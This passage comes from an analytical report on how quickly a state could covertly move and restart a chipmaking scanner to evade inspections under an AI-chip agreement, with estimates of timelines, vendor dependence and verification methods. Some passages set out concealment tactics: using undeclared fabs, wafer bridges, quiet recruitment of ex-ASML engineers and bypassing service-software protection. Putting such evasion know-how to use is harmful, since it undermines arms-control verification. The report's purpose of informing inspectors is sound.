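A state could avoid most of those deliveries by recycling the hydrogen. Edwards Vacuum, Bailey's employer, sells a system that purifies and reuses 70 to 80 per cent of it. At 80 per cent, the trailer would come about every three weeks. An electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water, could end the deliveries. Making 80 kilograms a day would take somewhat under 200 kilowatts, a modest addition to the scanner's own power demand.

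The used hydrogen also needs treatment, because it burns easily and may carry contaminants. Pumps on the level below draw it out, and other equipment then dilutes or destroys it. Edwards sells a modular unit for this that is less than two metres tall. Immersion scanners work at atmospheric pressure, as Singer notes in *EUV*, and need none of this equipment.

| Requirement | Immersion DUV scanner | Standard EUV scanner |
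|---|---|---|
| Floor | VC-D or VC-E | VC-D or VC-E |
| Cleanroom | About ISO class 5 | About ISO class 5 |
| Height | Ordinary fab ceiling | Ten feet above standard at Leixlip |
| Levels | Cleanroom and a support level | Four at Leixlip |
| Power | 0.1 to 0.2 megawatts (estimate) | About 1.1 megawatts |
| Cooling water | 150 to 300 litres a minute (estimate) | About 1,600 litres a minute (estimate) |
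| Hydrogen | None | About 600 standard litres a minute |
| Exhaust | Ordinary fab exhaust | Vacuum pumps and hydrogen treatment |

### How long Fab 34 took

Intel's new Fab 34 at Leixlip is the best public example of preparing a site for an EUV scanner. Engineers Ireland reports that the building needed 18 months of design and construction to receive the machine, and that preparing for its arrival took 20,000 hours of work. Intel had to design the building around the scanner's dimensions and make the ceiling ten feet (about three metres) higher than standard to fit the cranes.

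Twenty thousand hours is only about ten people's work for a year. A hundred people working 40 hours a week would finish in five weeks if they never had to wait for one another, but the job would take longer because concrete takes time to harden and pipes need testing before anyone connects them to a scanner. A government that could afford an EUV machine could easily afford this much labour.

The 18-month figure is harder to apply to a covert site. Intel was building a full-scale commercial fab, and a hall for one scanner would be a much smaller job. But Intel had experienced contractors and ASML's help, and it didn't have to hide the work. A year or more is a reasonable estimate for a state starting from bare ground. A state that already had a tall, solid building might need only several months.

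### The machines around the scanner

Besides etching and deposition machines, a scanner needs masks, instruments to check that each layer lines up, and a track, which coats wafers with light-sensitive resist and develops it.

Gilli and colleagues show that few companies supply some of these things. Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all EUV tracks. A small group of mostly Japanese firms makes the resists, two or three companies make the blank plates for EUV masks, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect the masks with EUV light. Each new resist must also be tested at length with the scanner and the machines around it.

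Their article is about whether China could copy an EUV scanner. A state relocating one has an advantage because it already has a fab with matching tracks, masks and resists, and can take some of them along. But it would then have to move more than one machine. Resist also spoils, so the hidden site would need fresh supplies.

A hidden production line has a much larger signature than a hidden scanner alone. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* estimates that EUV machines account for about 11 per cent of the electricity used in leading-edge fabs. If that ratio held at a hidden site, the rest of the site would use about eight megawatts for every megawatt the scanner used. The site would also take in large amounts of purified water and chemicals, produce waste water, and employ hundreds of people.

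A state could instead install only the scanner and its track in a hidden hall and send the wafers to an existing fab for etching and deposition. Suppose it wanted 1,000 finished wafers a month, each with 20 exposures on the hidden scanner. Wafers travel in sealed pods of 25, so this would take 800 pod round trips a month, or about 27 a day, which one van could handle. With 60 large processors on each wafer, this would yield up to 60,000 AI chips a month.

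If the hall stood next to the fab, it wouldn't need the van. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe two buildings of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that moves wafers between them. American export rules treat the buildings as separate fabs, although for production they are effectively one. A similar bridge could connect a hidden scanner hall to a fab that openly makes older chips and already has the power, water and staff. Inspectors at that fab could still detect the scheme by finding wafers with patterns too fine for its own scanners.

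### Building the site before the gap

A state could spend 18 months building a hall, test the floor, connect the hydrogen and wait for a gap in inspections. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't count construction time as part of its safety margin unless it has good reason to believe no suitable site exists.

Building the site in advance gives inspectors more time to find it. They could track sales of the pumps and hydrogen equipment that EUV machines need, as they might track the scanners themselves. They could also look inside for an empty hall with a pedestal, a heavy crane above it and several hundred capped pipes and cables, which would be hard to explain as anything but a place for an EUV scanner. A clean, stiff floor for an immersion machine would be much easier to explain innocently, since many older fabs have one.

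The hall is incriminating only if inspectors can enter it. A state could keep an EUV hall ready for years at little risk under an agreement that confined inspectors to declared fabs.

### Using a building that already exists

The easiest destination is a fab that already runs the same kind of scanner, because it has the height, cranes and hydrogen, and may have an empty bay. TechInsights counts 31 fabs with EUV scanners and expects 59 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city*. Existing fabs can also fit new types of scanner. SK hynix had a High-NA scanner assembled at its M16 fab in South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

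This matters less if all 31 fabs are declared, because a relocated scanner would show up as an extra machine at the next count unless the operator hid it or used it to replace another missing machine. A fab in a country outside the agreement would be a much better hiding place, although the scanner would have to cross a border to reach it.

Other buildings need more work. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum argued that height was "not necessarily a show stopper", because Intel had raised the ceiling of an old fab in Oregon to install overhead wafer transport for larger wafers. The contributor called the job a massive renovation. This is some evidence that an old building can be made taller, but it gives little reason to think the work would be quick.

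Floors can be improved too. *Cutting Edge Semiconductor Facility In An Old Building On A High Floor?*, by the vibration consultancy VEC, describes a chip company that wanted to put vibration-sensitive machines on a high floor of a 50-year-old office building. VEC surveyed the building and worked with the architect to stiffen the floor. A patent, *Method for improved semiconductor processing equipment tool pedestal / pad vibration isolation*, proposes pedestals and floor-to-ceiling braces to bring outdated buildings up to the requirements of advanced lithography machines. Neither source shows that an EUV scanner has worked in such a building, but both suggest that an unsuitable floor isn't a permanent obstacle.

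A state could move an immersion scanner into an ordinary fab for older chips. The fab would already have a clean, stiff floor and other DUV scanners, so the relocated scanner might need little more than a pedestal and some pipework. Many such fabs exist, and an agreement aimed at AI chips might not require states to declare them. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment can have it delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab, whether or not export rules restrict that fab. The second premise therefore gives an inspectorate very little protection against the relocation of an immersion scanner unless the agreement also covers older fabs.

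### What outsiders saw in China

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine gives some idea of how long a state can hide a site. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, built partly from salvaged ASML components. The prototype was producing EUV light and filled nearly an entire factory floor, much more space than an ASML scanner needs.

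The public learned about it in December 2025, most of a year after the team finished it and about six years after the wider programme began. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, had said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. Official confirmation came in October 2026, when Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China was working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

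The project's secrecy depended on controlling its staff. Reuters' sources said that recruits from ASML worked under false names, with matching identity cards, and that nobody outside the compound was supposed to know they were there. Huawei kept its teams isolated from one another, and some staff slept on site during the working week and had limited access to phones. People who knew about the project still disclosed it. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that satellite images, electricity use or hydrogen deliveries revealed the laboratory.

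The case is a limited test. No inspectorate had a right to enter the building or was watching it for this purpose, and intelligence agencies may have known about it before Reuters did. The laboratory also did not need the steady traffic of a production site. The prototype had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it, and still had not in August 2026 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The case shows that a state can hide one very large EUV machine in a city for many months, but not that it can hide a chip factory.

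Chip factories are much harder to miss. Three large plants linked to Huawei have been under construction since 2022 at Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes satellite images of the site from 2022 and April 2025, which the Financial Times obtained from Planet Labs. According to TrendForce, the images showed distinctive factories taking shape quickly. Rumours that Huawei was helping to build several fabs had already appeared in 2023.

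The images didn't establish who was running the three plants. The Financial Times attributed one to Huawei and the other two to the firms SiCarrier and SwaySure, based on the images, visits to the area and people close to the companies. In *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, Tsai and Li report that other sources thought the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. They also describe at least 11 fabs that Huawei is believed to control under other companies' names. Some of the evidence for that control is talk among factory employees.

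Patel and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used satellite images to study neighbouring Chinese fabs. The images showed a fab under export restrictions across the street from an unrestricted one, but not whether equipment or wafers passed between them. An inspectorate could use such images to list buildings large enough to hold a production line, but it would have to send someone inside to find out which scanners they contained. The list might also omit an ordinary-looking building that held a single scanner.

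## Reinstallation and requalification time

Once the crates are inside a suitable building, engineers have to reassemble the scanner and restore its accuracy. The third premise is that this takes months. The evidence comes mostly from press releases and trade news, which use words like "installed" loosely.

### Four milestones that reports confuse

A scanner is mechanically assembled when its modules stand on the pedestal, connected to one another and to the building's power, water and gases, but it can't print yet. First exposure comes when light travels through the whole machine and marks the resist on a wafer. Later, the customer runs an acceptance test, which *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (Van Gerven, 2025) defines as a formal check that the machine meets its contract's figures for performance, accuracy and throughput under fab-like conditions.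 Qualification for production comes last, and requires the fab's engineers to show that wafers printed on the scanner turn into working chips at an acceptable rate.

TechPowerUp's *Intel Installs First EUV Tool in Irish Fab 34* (April 2022) reported that Intel had "finalised the installation" of the Leixlip scanner. The machine did not produce EUV light until eight months later, so at most its main modules can have been in place in April.

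The term "first light" is equally ambiguous. At Leixlip, Intel used it to mean that the light source had started working. In February 2024, ASML used it for a later step on a High-NA machine in its own laboratory at Veldhoven, when light reached the resist on a wafer. "The light source was already working, now we have the photons 'in resist'," its spokesman Marc Assinck explained in Tom's Hardware's *Intel and ASML achieve first light milestone*. The headline credits both companies, although crews were still assembling Intel's own machine in Oregon. Even first light on the wafer means only that the tool works, not that it performs fully, according to Reuters' *ASML reaches 'first light' milestone on first High NA EUV tool* (2024).

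A scanner may not be ready for production even after it has been accepted. High-NA scanners can still be out of action for long periods while engineers adjust or repair them, according to *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, 2026). These machines were available about 80 per cent of the time in February 2026. By July, availability was 84 per cent, and ASML wanted to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026).

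### From the pedestal to first exposure

The crew sets the heavy modules on the pedestal and adjusts their supports until the machine is level. The isolators that shield it from vibration work properly only if each carries its intended share of the weight. Then the crew reconnects the pipes and cables and checks for leaks. A large crew saves time partly because an EUV scanner's equipment is spread over several floors, so different teams can work at once.

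Engineers then have to restore the vacuum in an EUV scanner, because air absorbs EUV light. Surfaces that have been exposed to air give off water vapour and traces of oil for days. Engineers have to pump this out and measure what remains before they switch on the EUV light, which can turn oily vapour into a film of carbon on the mirrors. If the film makes each of eleven mirrors reflect one per cent less light, about 10 per cent less reaches the wafer. Movers can shorten this step by keeping the modules sealed during the journey.

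Engineers must also realign the light source after a move. According to Intel, its laser fires 50,000 times a second and hits each droplet of tin twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into the plasma that emits EUV light. The laser beam reaches the droplets from the floor below, and engineers have to realign its whole path. They must also aim the source's light into the scanner's mirrors, then measure the image and adjust the mirrors until the image has the right shape.

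An immersion DUV scanner doesn't need the vacuum or tin that an EUV scanner does. The crew still has to align its laser and lens and get the film of water flowing under the lens without bubbles.

Engineers next calibrate the stages, which carry the wafer and the mask. Sensors track each stage's position, but they have small errors that transport can change. Engineers move the stage through its full range, print test patterns and build a map of corrections. They can't rush this while the room's temperature is still settling, because warming a silicon wafer by 0.01°C increases its radius by about 4 nanometres.

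### Focus, dose and overlay

The crew must now measure three things on test wafers, including focus, the height at which the image is sharp. The permitted focus error is roughly proportional to λ ÷ NA², so a High-NA machine has little more than a third of the tolerance of a standard EUV machine.

Dose, the amount of light that reaches each part of the wafer, affects the width of the printed lines. A higher dose also slows the scanner, because each wafer takes longer to expose. A difference in dose probably explains why van Gerven gives the throughput of the EXE:5200B, ASML's High-NA production model, as 175 wafers an hour in one article on acceptance testing and 135 in another.

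Overlay is the accuracy with which one layer lands on another, and here the tolerances are tiny. Intel attributed the EXE:5200B's figure of 0.7 nanometres to better stage control, sensor calibration and isolation from the environment, in a post reproduced by Chen (2025), in *Intel completes installation of EXE:5200B High-NA EUV tool*. Engineers would have to check all of these again after a move. (Chen's title says "installation", but the post announces an acceptance test.)

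A scanner can print fine lines before it is fully calibrated. ASML's machine at Veldhoven, a new kind of scanner, made its first exposure in February 2024 and had printed record-breaking lines 10 nanometres wide by April, perhaps two months later. Intel says the machine's optics, sensors and stages had completed only "coarse calibration" by then. But fine lines on a test wafer don't have to align with an earlier layer.

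### Matching the other scanners

Most fabs print a chip's layers on several scanners, so each machine's small distortions have to match the others'. A scanner exposes a rectangle 26 millimetres wide. If a relocated scanner enlarges its pattern by one part in ten million, the pattern is 1.3 nanometres out of place at the rectangle's edge, 13 millimetres from the centre.

Recent EUV scanners allow little misalignment between layers printed on two different machines, known as "matched machine overlay". ASML (2023) specifies 1.1 nanometres for its NXE:3600D and 1.5 for the older NXE:3400C. ASML's best results, at the factory and at customers' sites, were between 0.6 and 0.8 nanometres. To match a relocated scanner, engineers use it to print a layer over one printed by another machine, measure the misalignment across the wafer and enter corrections. A careful state would expose a set of reference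 wafers before the move and take them along.

If one scanner prints all the finest layers, its distortions repeat in each and largely cancel. A hidden hall with a single EUV scanner would therefore avoid part of the matching problem, but its EUV layers would still have to line up with the layers printed by DUV scanners. Matching also matters a lot for immersion machines, because multiple patterning splits one layer into several exposures. If two badly matched machines share those exposures, the spacing between neighbouring lines comes out wrong.

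### Requalifying the recipes

A recipe is the set of instructions for printing one layer of one product, including dose, focus and overlay corrections. The old settings are a good starting point at the new site, but the scanner has changed slightly and may have a different track. Engineers have to print each layer, measure it and adjust the recipe, then follow some wafers through etching to check the result.

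A chip that needs 20 exposures on the relocated scanner needs about 20 recipes. If each recipe takes two days, the engineers need 40 days to do them one after another, or ten days if they can do four at a time.

In *Setup Time, Tool Qualification, and Cycle Time*, Robinson (2024) notes that foundries tend to require at least two qualified machines for every recipe before they release a new product. In Robinson's model, a second qualified machine roughly halves the average time a batch spends at that step, because batches no longer wait out a long breakdown. A state with one hidden EUV scanner couldn't follow this rule. It would have fewer machines to qualify, but its whole line would wait whenever the scanner failed.

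### Dated installations

The Leixlip scanner is the most relevant case because it had already stood in another fab. It arrived in March 2022 and produced its first EUV light nine months later, in the week of 27 December, according to a notice Intel issued that day (Intel, 2022). Intel (2023) announced that the fab was in high-volume production on 29 September 2023, another nine months later.

Intel may have been able to go faster. According to Intel, the resist track that works with the scanner reached Leixlip in January 2022 and was the new fab's first huge chipmaking tool. Intel says its typical fab has about 1,200 advanced tools, so a scanner ready in the summer of 2022 would have had few other machines to work with. The nine months to first light therefore include an unknown amount of waiting, and the nine months after it reflect the time needed to start a factory more than the time needed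 to restart a scanner.

According to DatacenterDynamics' *Intel completes assembly of High NA EUV lithography tool at Oregon fab*, ASML shipped Intel's first High-NA system in December 2023, it reached Oregon in January 2024, and by April Intel had finished assembling it and started calibration. Forecasts made during the work differed on how long it would take. Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool* put installation and calibration together at six months. An earlier Tom's Hardware article allowed about six months for installation alone, by 250 engineers, followed by weeks or months of calibration, but assembly evidently went faster than that implied.

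It is unclear how long Intel took to install and qualify its EXE:5200B, because the shipment date is uncertain. In *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, van Gerven (2025) reported in July 2025 that the first machine of this type was being installed, "almost certainly at Intel". But the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had finished assembling one by early September, according to *SK Hynix installs high-NA EUV production tool* (van Gerven, 2025), and van Gerven later wrote that SK Hynix had been the first to start. The July machine may therefore have gone to SK Hynix. Intel announced on 15 December that its own machine had passed acceptance. If the July machine was Intel's, shipment to acceptance took about five months or slightly more. Otherwise Intel probably needed less time.

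Rapidus was quicker to expose a wafer. Rapidus (2024) announced the delivery of its first EUV machine, a standard NXE:3800E, and the start of installation on 18 December 2024. It made its first exposure on 1 April 2025, 104 days later. TrendForce reports that its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said no company had done this within three months of delivery. The fab was also new. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and completed the cleanroom in 2024, according to a company statement on Design & Reuse.

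In July 2025 Rapidus printed its first circuits with its most advanced process, but Koike did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). This was seven months after delivery. Part of that time went into developing a new process, a step that a state moving a scanner from a working line could avoid.

| Machine | Delivery | Assembly complete | First light or exposure | Acceptance | Volume production |
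|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV, Oregon to Leixlip | March 2022 | Reported April 2022, doubtful | December 2022 (source only) | — | September 2023 |
| Intel's first High-NA | January 2024 | April 2024 | — | — | Mainly a research machine |
| Intel's EXE:5200B | July 2025 or later | — | — | December 2025 | First 14A chips planned for 2027 |
| Rapidus's first EUV | December 2024 | — | 1 April 2025 | — | Planned for 2027 |

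### Immersion and second-hand machines

Relocation is an ordinary service for DUV scanners. On its page *Customer support*, ASML offers to plan a customer's move, send installation engineers who follow its standard sequences, and rent out the necessary tools. It can also refurbish the machine during the same project to restore its original performance. The page gives no duration for a move. All the scanners ASML had refurbished by 2023 were DUV machines, according to its *Revitalization through refurbishment*, so engineers have much more practice restoring used DUV scanners than used EUV ones.

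Manufacturers have also designed some immersion scanners for quick installation. Nikon's *The NSR-S635E immersion scanner realizes ultra-high precision and productivity* says that building the machine from separate units "dramatically" reduces installation time, and Nikon describes a similar benefit for its NSR-S622D. These are sales claims and don't give a number of days, but they suggest that a crew can remove and refit large units without rebuilding everything inside them.

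No immersion scanner has a public record as detailed as the one for Leixlip, so any estimate has to start from the EUV cases and subtract the work due to the vacuum, the tin source, most of the weight and several floors of supporting equipment. The remaining work probably takes weeks if the crew has done it before. Stage calibration and overlay work shrink much less than the rest because they require nearly the same accuracy.

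### Assembly at the customer's site

ASML used to assemble a development machine at Veldhoven, check that it worked, take it apart and ship it. For Intel's High-NA system, ASML tested the modules separately on stands and sent them straight to Oregon, according to Tom's Hardware. AleksandarK reports in *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation* that ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, says this saves time and money.

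The time saving comes from skipping a round of assembly and dismantling at the factory, so it does not apply to a relocated scanner. Whoever moves the scanner has to dismantle it at the old site and reassemble it at the new one, however ASML first delivered it.

Direct assembly might help a later move in a different way, by giving engineers a tested procedure for joining the modules inside a fab. Intel's second High-NA system was installed faster than its first because of the experience gained, according to the SemiWiki user XYang2023 in *ASML*. A crew that had assembled a scanner at the declared fab could use its experience at a secret one. But it would not have ASML's test stands, so it might discover damage to a module in transit only after assembling and starting the whole machine.

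### A state in a hurry

Commercial times could overstate the minimum time a government would need. A company wants a high yield (the share of chips that work) for many products over many years. A government might settle for one product and a yield too low to keep a company in business. With 60 large processors on a wafer and a yield of 10 per cent, each wafer gives six working chips. If each processor matched an H100, three wafers would give 18 chips, which exceeds the 16-chip threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

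Some of the usual testing is also precautionary. In 2022 ASML described "fast shipments", which skip some factory tests and leave final testing to the customer's site. This gives customers earlier access to wafer output, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results*. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML now plans to cut the time to build and test an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, says quality won't suffer and customers are open to the idea.

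Low standards save time mainly at the end of the process. A state that will accept a 10 per cent yield still has to assemble the machine, pump it down and get the source working, and these steps take most of the time before first exposure. It can then skip the formal acceptance test, qualify only one set of recipes and ignore the speed target.

Accepting looser overlay shortens requalification only up to a point. If a design tolerates 3 nanometres of misalignment and the scanner is misaligned by 5 nanometres, connections will miss over large areas of every wafer, and the yield could fall to almost nothing. The state could order a design with wider spacing that tolerates more misalignment. That design would need new masks, but the state could have them made before the inspection gap.

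Companies also work quickly when they install a scanner. ASML says that a stopped machine can cost its customer thousands of euros a minute, or well over a million a day. This puts pressure on a working fab, though less on one that is still waiting for other equipment. Rapidus had government money and a public deadline, and its chief executive boasted about a first exposure after three and a half months. A secret project might be faster, but it would be surprising if it were five times faster.

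### Who did the work

All of these times depended on help from the scanner's maker, including more than 100 ASML staff at Leixlip. Intel's High-NA machine was forecast to need 250 engineers for six months, or 125 engineer-years of work. At the same rate, 50 engineers would need two and a half years.

That comparison is too crude, because not everyone can work in the bay at once and some of the 250 were there to learn a new type of machine. Skill probably matters more than numbers. Members of the Leixlip team had spent time at the Oregon fab before their scanner arrived, and ASML still worked alongside them. A crew without the right alignment tools, or without anyone who had rebuilt a scanner before, might never reach first exposure. Whether a state could find people with that experience elsewhere falls under the fourth premise, that the vendor is indispensable.

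A state is unlikely to save time by skipping tests unless it has a skilled crew. A crew that has assembled ten scanners can guess which checks are safe to omit, but a crew improvising without ASML would need the tests to find its own mistakes.

### Estimates of the minimum relocation time

The figures below are estimates of the time from switching the scanner off to exposing wafers well enough for some of the chips to work. They assume a crew that can do the job and a move within one country to a finished building, with the track, masks, resist and other machines already in place.

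| Stage | EUV: low | EUV: central | EUV: high | Immersion: low | Immersion: central | Immersion: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling and transport | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Reassembly to first exposure | 8 weeks | 15 weeks | 39 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Calibration and recipes | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 26 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
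| Total | 13 weeks | 28 weeks | 77 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks |

The low EUV estimate is about three months. It assumes experienced engineers working round the clock, no serious damage, a single product and a very poor yield. It allows eight weeks to first exposure, roughly half what Rapidus needed, which is a guess at how quickly a determined government could do it. The central estimate, a little over six months, uses Rapidus's time to first exposure and allows two months to reach a modest yield. The high estimate, about a year and a half, uses Leixlip's time to first exposure and adds half a year for a crew with little outside help. All three estimates are for a standard EUV machine. A High-NA scanner would probably take longer because it is larger, has tighter tolerances and has so far been less reliable.

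The low, middle and high estimates for immersion scanners are about one month, two and a half months and six months. The low estimate assumes a crew that has moved the same model before and a fab that already runs similar scanners. The high estimate assumes a few damaged parts and trouble matching the scanner to the fab's other machines. These estimates are less certain than the EUV ones because there is no published record of an installation to check them against.

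Finished chips would come later. If a wafer needs 60 passes through the scanners and the line completes one a day, processing takes two months. A state could save some of this time by having partly processed wafers ready when the scanner starts, but the finest layers tend to come early in the sequence, so the wafers would still need much of the work. The low estimates matter most to an inspectorate choosing how often to visit, and the low estimate for immersion scanners is only four weeks.

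## Vendor involvement and the 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

Even a fast relocation needs a crew that knows how to dismantle and rebuild a scanner. According to the fourth premise, only the scanner's maker can supply that crew, and the maker would refuse or raise the alarm. ASML made much the same argument in 2026, when the American government suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China.

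### What the maker brings to a move

Movers handle a scanner with special fixtures, such as lifting frames shaped to each module and clamps that keep the stages and optics from shifting on the road. ASML rents out tools for moving DUV machines. A state that couldn't rent a set could have one made before an inspection gap began, because the fixtures are mostly precise steelwork and its engineers could measure the scanner.

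Trained people are harder to replace. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. But in China both companies hire engineers locally for this work, and the subcontractors that toolmakers often use would be Chinese firms. ASML may send people from the Netherlands for certain specialised jobs.

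Local hiring weakens the fourth premise. ASML as a company might refuse to help, but many engineers who know its machines live in the country that wants to move one, and the government could hire or threaten them. Former ASML staff have worked in secret on the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, a harder task than rebuilding a finished machine. ASML would probably notice if thirty of its engineers in one country resigned in the same month, so a careful state would recruit slowly or look for people who had already left.

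Few people have dismantled an EUV scanner and rebuilt it elsewhere. Many more have installed one, since ASML ships dozens a year. A crew of experienced installers could probably work out how to dismantle one by reversing the installation steps, though they would make mistakes.

The scanner's control software travels with the machine, so the customer keeps what it needs for daily operation. Rebuilding a scanner also requires service software, which tests modules one at a time and changes settings that operators never touch. If ASML protects those functions with passwords or expiring licences, the crew would need a current engineer's credentials or a way to bypass the protection. Outsiders cannot easily judge how long a government would need to defeat it.

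Every advanced fab has instruments that measure overlay and line width on finished wafers. With some rented equipment, these may be enough to calibrate a DUV scanner, but realigning the mirrors or laser path of an EUV scanner may need instruments that only ASML and its suppliers have.

Spare parts for DUV machines come from several companies. A DUV scanner's light source is an excimer laser, which wears out and which an ASML engineer normally replaces. According to ChinaTalk, the laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton, and the Chinese firm Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute. ChinaTalk also describes a widespread trade in unauthorised parts, some based on leaked designs. EUV light sources have no comparable second supplier.

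The table gives rough judgements of who could replace the maker. Specialist movers such as NSTAR could disconnect, pack and carry either type of scanner, but would need someone else to restore its accuracy.

| Contribution | EUV scanner | DUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Handling fixtures | The customer, if it kept some or had copies made | The customer, a specialist mover or a rental |
| Trained crew | Current or former ASML engineers | Former engineers, subcontractors and some fab staff |
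| Software access | Probably ASML alone for deep diagnosis | The maker, or former engineers who know a way round |
| Calibration tools | The fab for wafer measurements, ASML and its suppliers for the optics | Mostly the fab |
| Spare parts | ASML, or a stock the customer built up earlier | Laser makers and unauthorised vendors as well as the maker |

Parts affect how long a hidden scanner keeps running more than how soon it starts. Poor maintenance might cut the running time of the scanner in the opening example from 7,000 hours a year to 2,600, or about 30 per cent of the year. The scanner could still support 19,500 finished wafers a year, down from 52,500, and those 19,500 would have room for 1.17 million large processors.

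Estimates of how long DUV machines would last without their makers' support vary. ChinaTalk cites experts who think advanced tools in China would all stop within a year, but it expects Chinese fabs to keep going, though with more trouble getting parts than doing maintenance. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that wants to end the servicing, says losing that support could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Even in a year, a relocated machine could produce a large number of chips.

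The vendor's help is therefore nearly indispensable for restarting an EUV scanner, unless a state has recruited people with the necessary expertise. For a DUV scanner, that help mainly saves time and prevents mistakes.

### Lutnick's claim and ASML's answer

By mid-June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had raised the matter with senior ASML executives in several meetings. DutchNews reports that Lutnick told them the American government believed an EUV system could be operating in China. ASML's shares fell after Bloomberg broke the story.

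ASML denied the claim on 19 June. It told Reuters that it had sent China no EUV machines at all, and no parts or other equipment "specially designed" for them (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The denial does not cover ordinary parts that an EUV machine shares with other equipment.

ASML also gave American officials its list of 314 working and 26 decommissioned machines, which it said were all the EUV machines it had produced. It said that none was in China, that it would detect any loss of connectivity, and that customers could not relocate a machine without ASML. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML also said that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

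Unnamed American officials then went further, telling Bloomberg they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and alleging that it had shipped EUV components and equipment for transporting the machines. ASML denied this too. The officials declined to provide evidence, saying the information was too sensitive, and the commerce department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. DutchNews notes that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

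The Dutch government supported ASML without ruling out the claim. Its foreign ministry said it enforced export licensing very strictly, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in late June to make the same case. On 2 July Sjoerdsma told The Economist that the Netherlands was not investigating the allegation, but would do so if there were something to investigate.

Many specialists doubted that a whole machine could have reached China. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea because the machine is so heavy and needs installation, calibration and service. The Economist found similar scepticism, although some of its sources thought related components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real issue was ASML's legal trade in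 DUV machines. People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

The American government had published no evidence for the claim when The Economist wrote about it in July. A source who reported an EUV machine running in China could have seen the Shenzhen prototype, which contains salvaged ASML components, but nothing public shows that Lutnick was referring to it.

### What an outside inspector could have checked

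ASML's count failed to settle the dispute partly because ASML had an interest in the answer. The Economist puts ASML's DUV-related exports to China at about a third of the company's 2025 revenue, and the accusation came while Congress was considering restrictions on that trade. The count also relied on ASML's own records, so ASML could have produced the same list even if it had broken the rules.

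According to DutchNews, Bloomberg remarked that the episode left ASML to prove a negative. This one is easier to prove than most, because ASML's list has only 340 machines, each with a serial number, and an independent inspector could have gone to see them.

Sampling would not have been much use, because an inspector who checks 170 of 340 machines at random has only an even chance of discovering that one is missing. A full count would have been feasible, however, because the machines are concentrated in a few places. Suppose there are 40 sites (the 31 fabs plus laboratories and stores of decommissioned machines) and a team needs three days for each, including travel. Ten teams could then visit every site in 12 days.

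A count that quick would also prevent one working scanner from being counted at two sites, since moving one takes months. Inspectors would still have to guard against decoys. One inspector could stand beside a scanner while a colleague at ASML's headquarters read its live data. The inspector could choose a moment on the spot and ask the operator to pause the scanner, and the colleague could check that the data stopped. This would link an entry in ASML's records to a physical machine, which neither inspector could do alone. A decommissioned scanner has no live data, so inspectors would have to open it and compare its main modules with ASML's build records.

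If all 340 machines were where ASML said, the claim that one of them had reached China would be false. But the inspectors still wouldn't know whether China had a machine that was either assembled from parts or built by its own engineers. To find out, they would have to enter the building where American officials thought the machine was. The officials would have to tell them the location, and China would have to let them in.

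An agreement on AI chips could make both steps more likely. It could let a state give the inspectorate a location in confidence, without publishing how it learned of it, and oblige the accused state to admit inspectors within a fixed time. In 2026 there was no neutral body to receive Lutnick's information or audit ASML's list, so outsiders could only compare a secret allegation with the company's assurance.

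### What a lost connection means

ASML's claim that it would detect a loss of connectivity is plausible, because dismantling a scanner cuts its power and stops its normal stream of data. But the data also stops when a fab's network fails or a customer disconnects the machine. Chipmakers guard their production recipes closely, so they may prefer to keep a machine offline.

Suppose that each of the 314 working machines goes offline for more than a day once a year, and that a state attempts one covert relocation in ten years. ASML would receive about six alarms a week, and only one in roughly 3,140 would come from a relocation, so a single alarm would not justify accusing a government.

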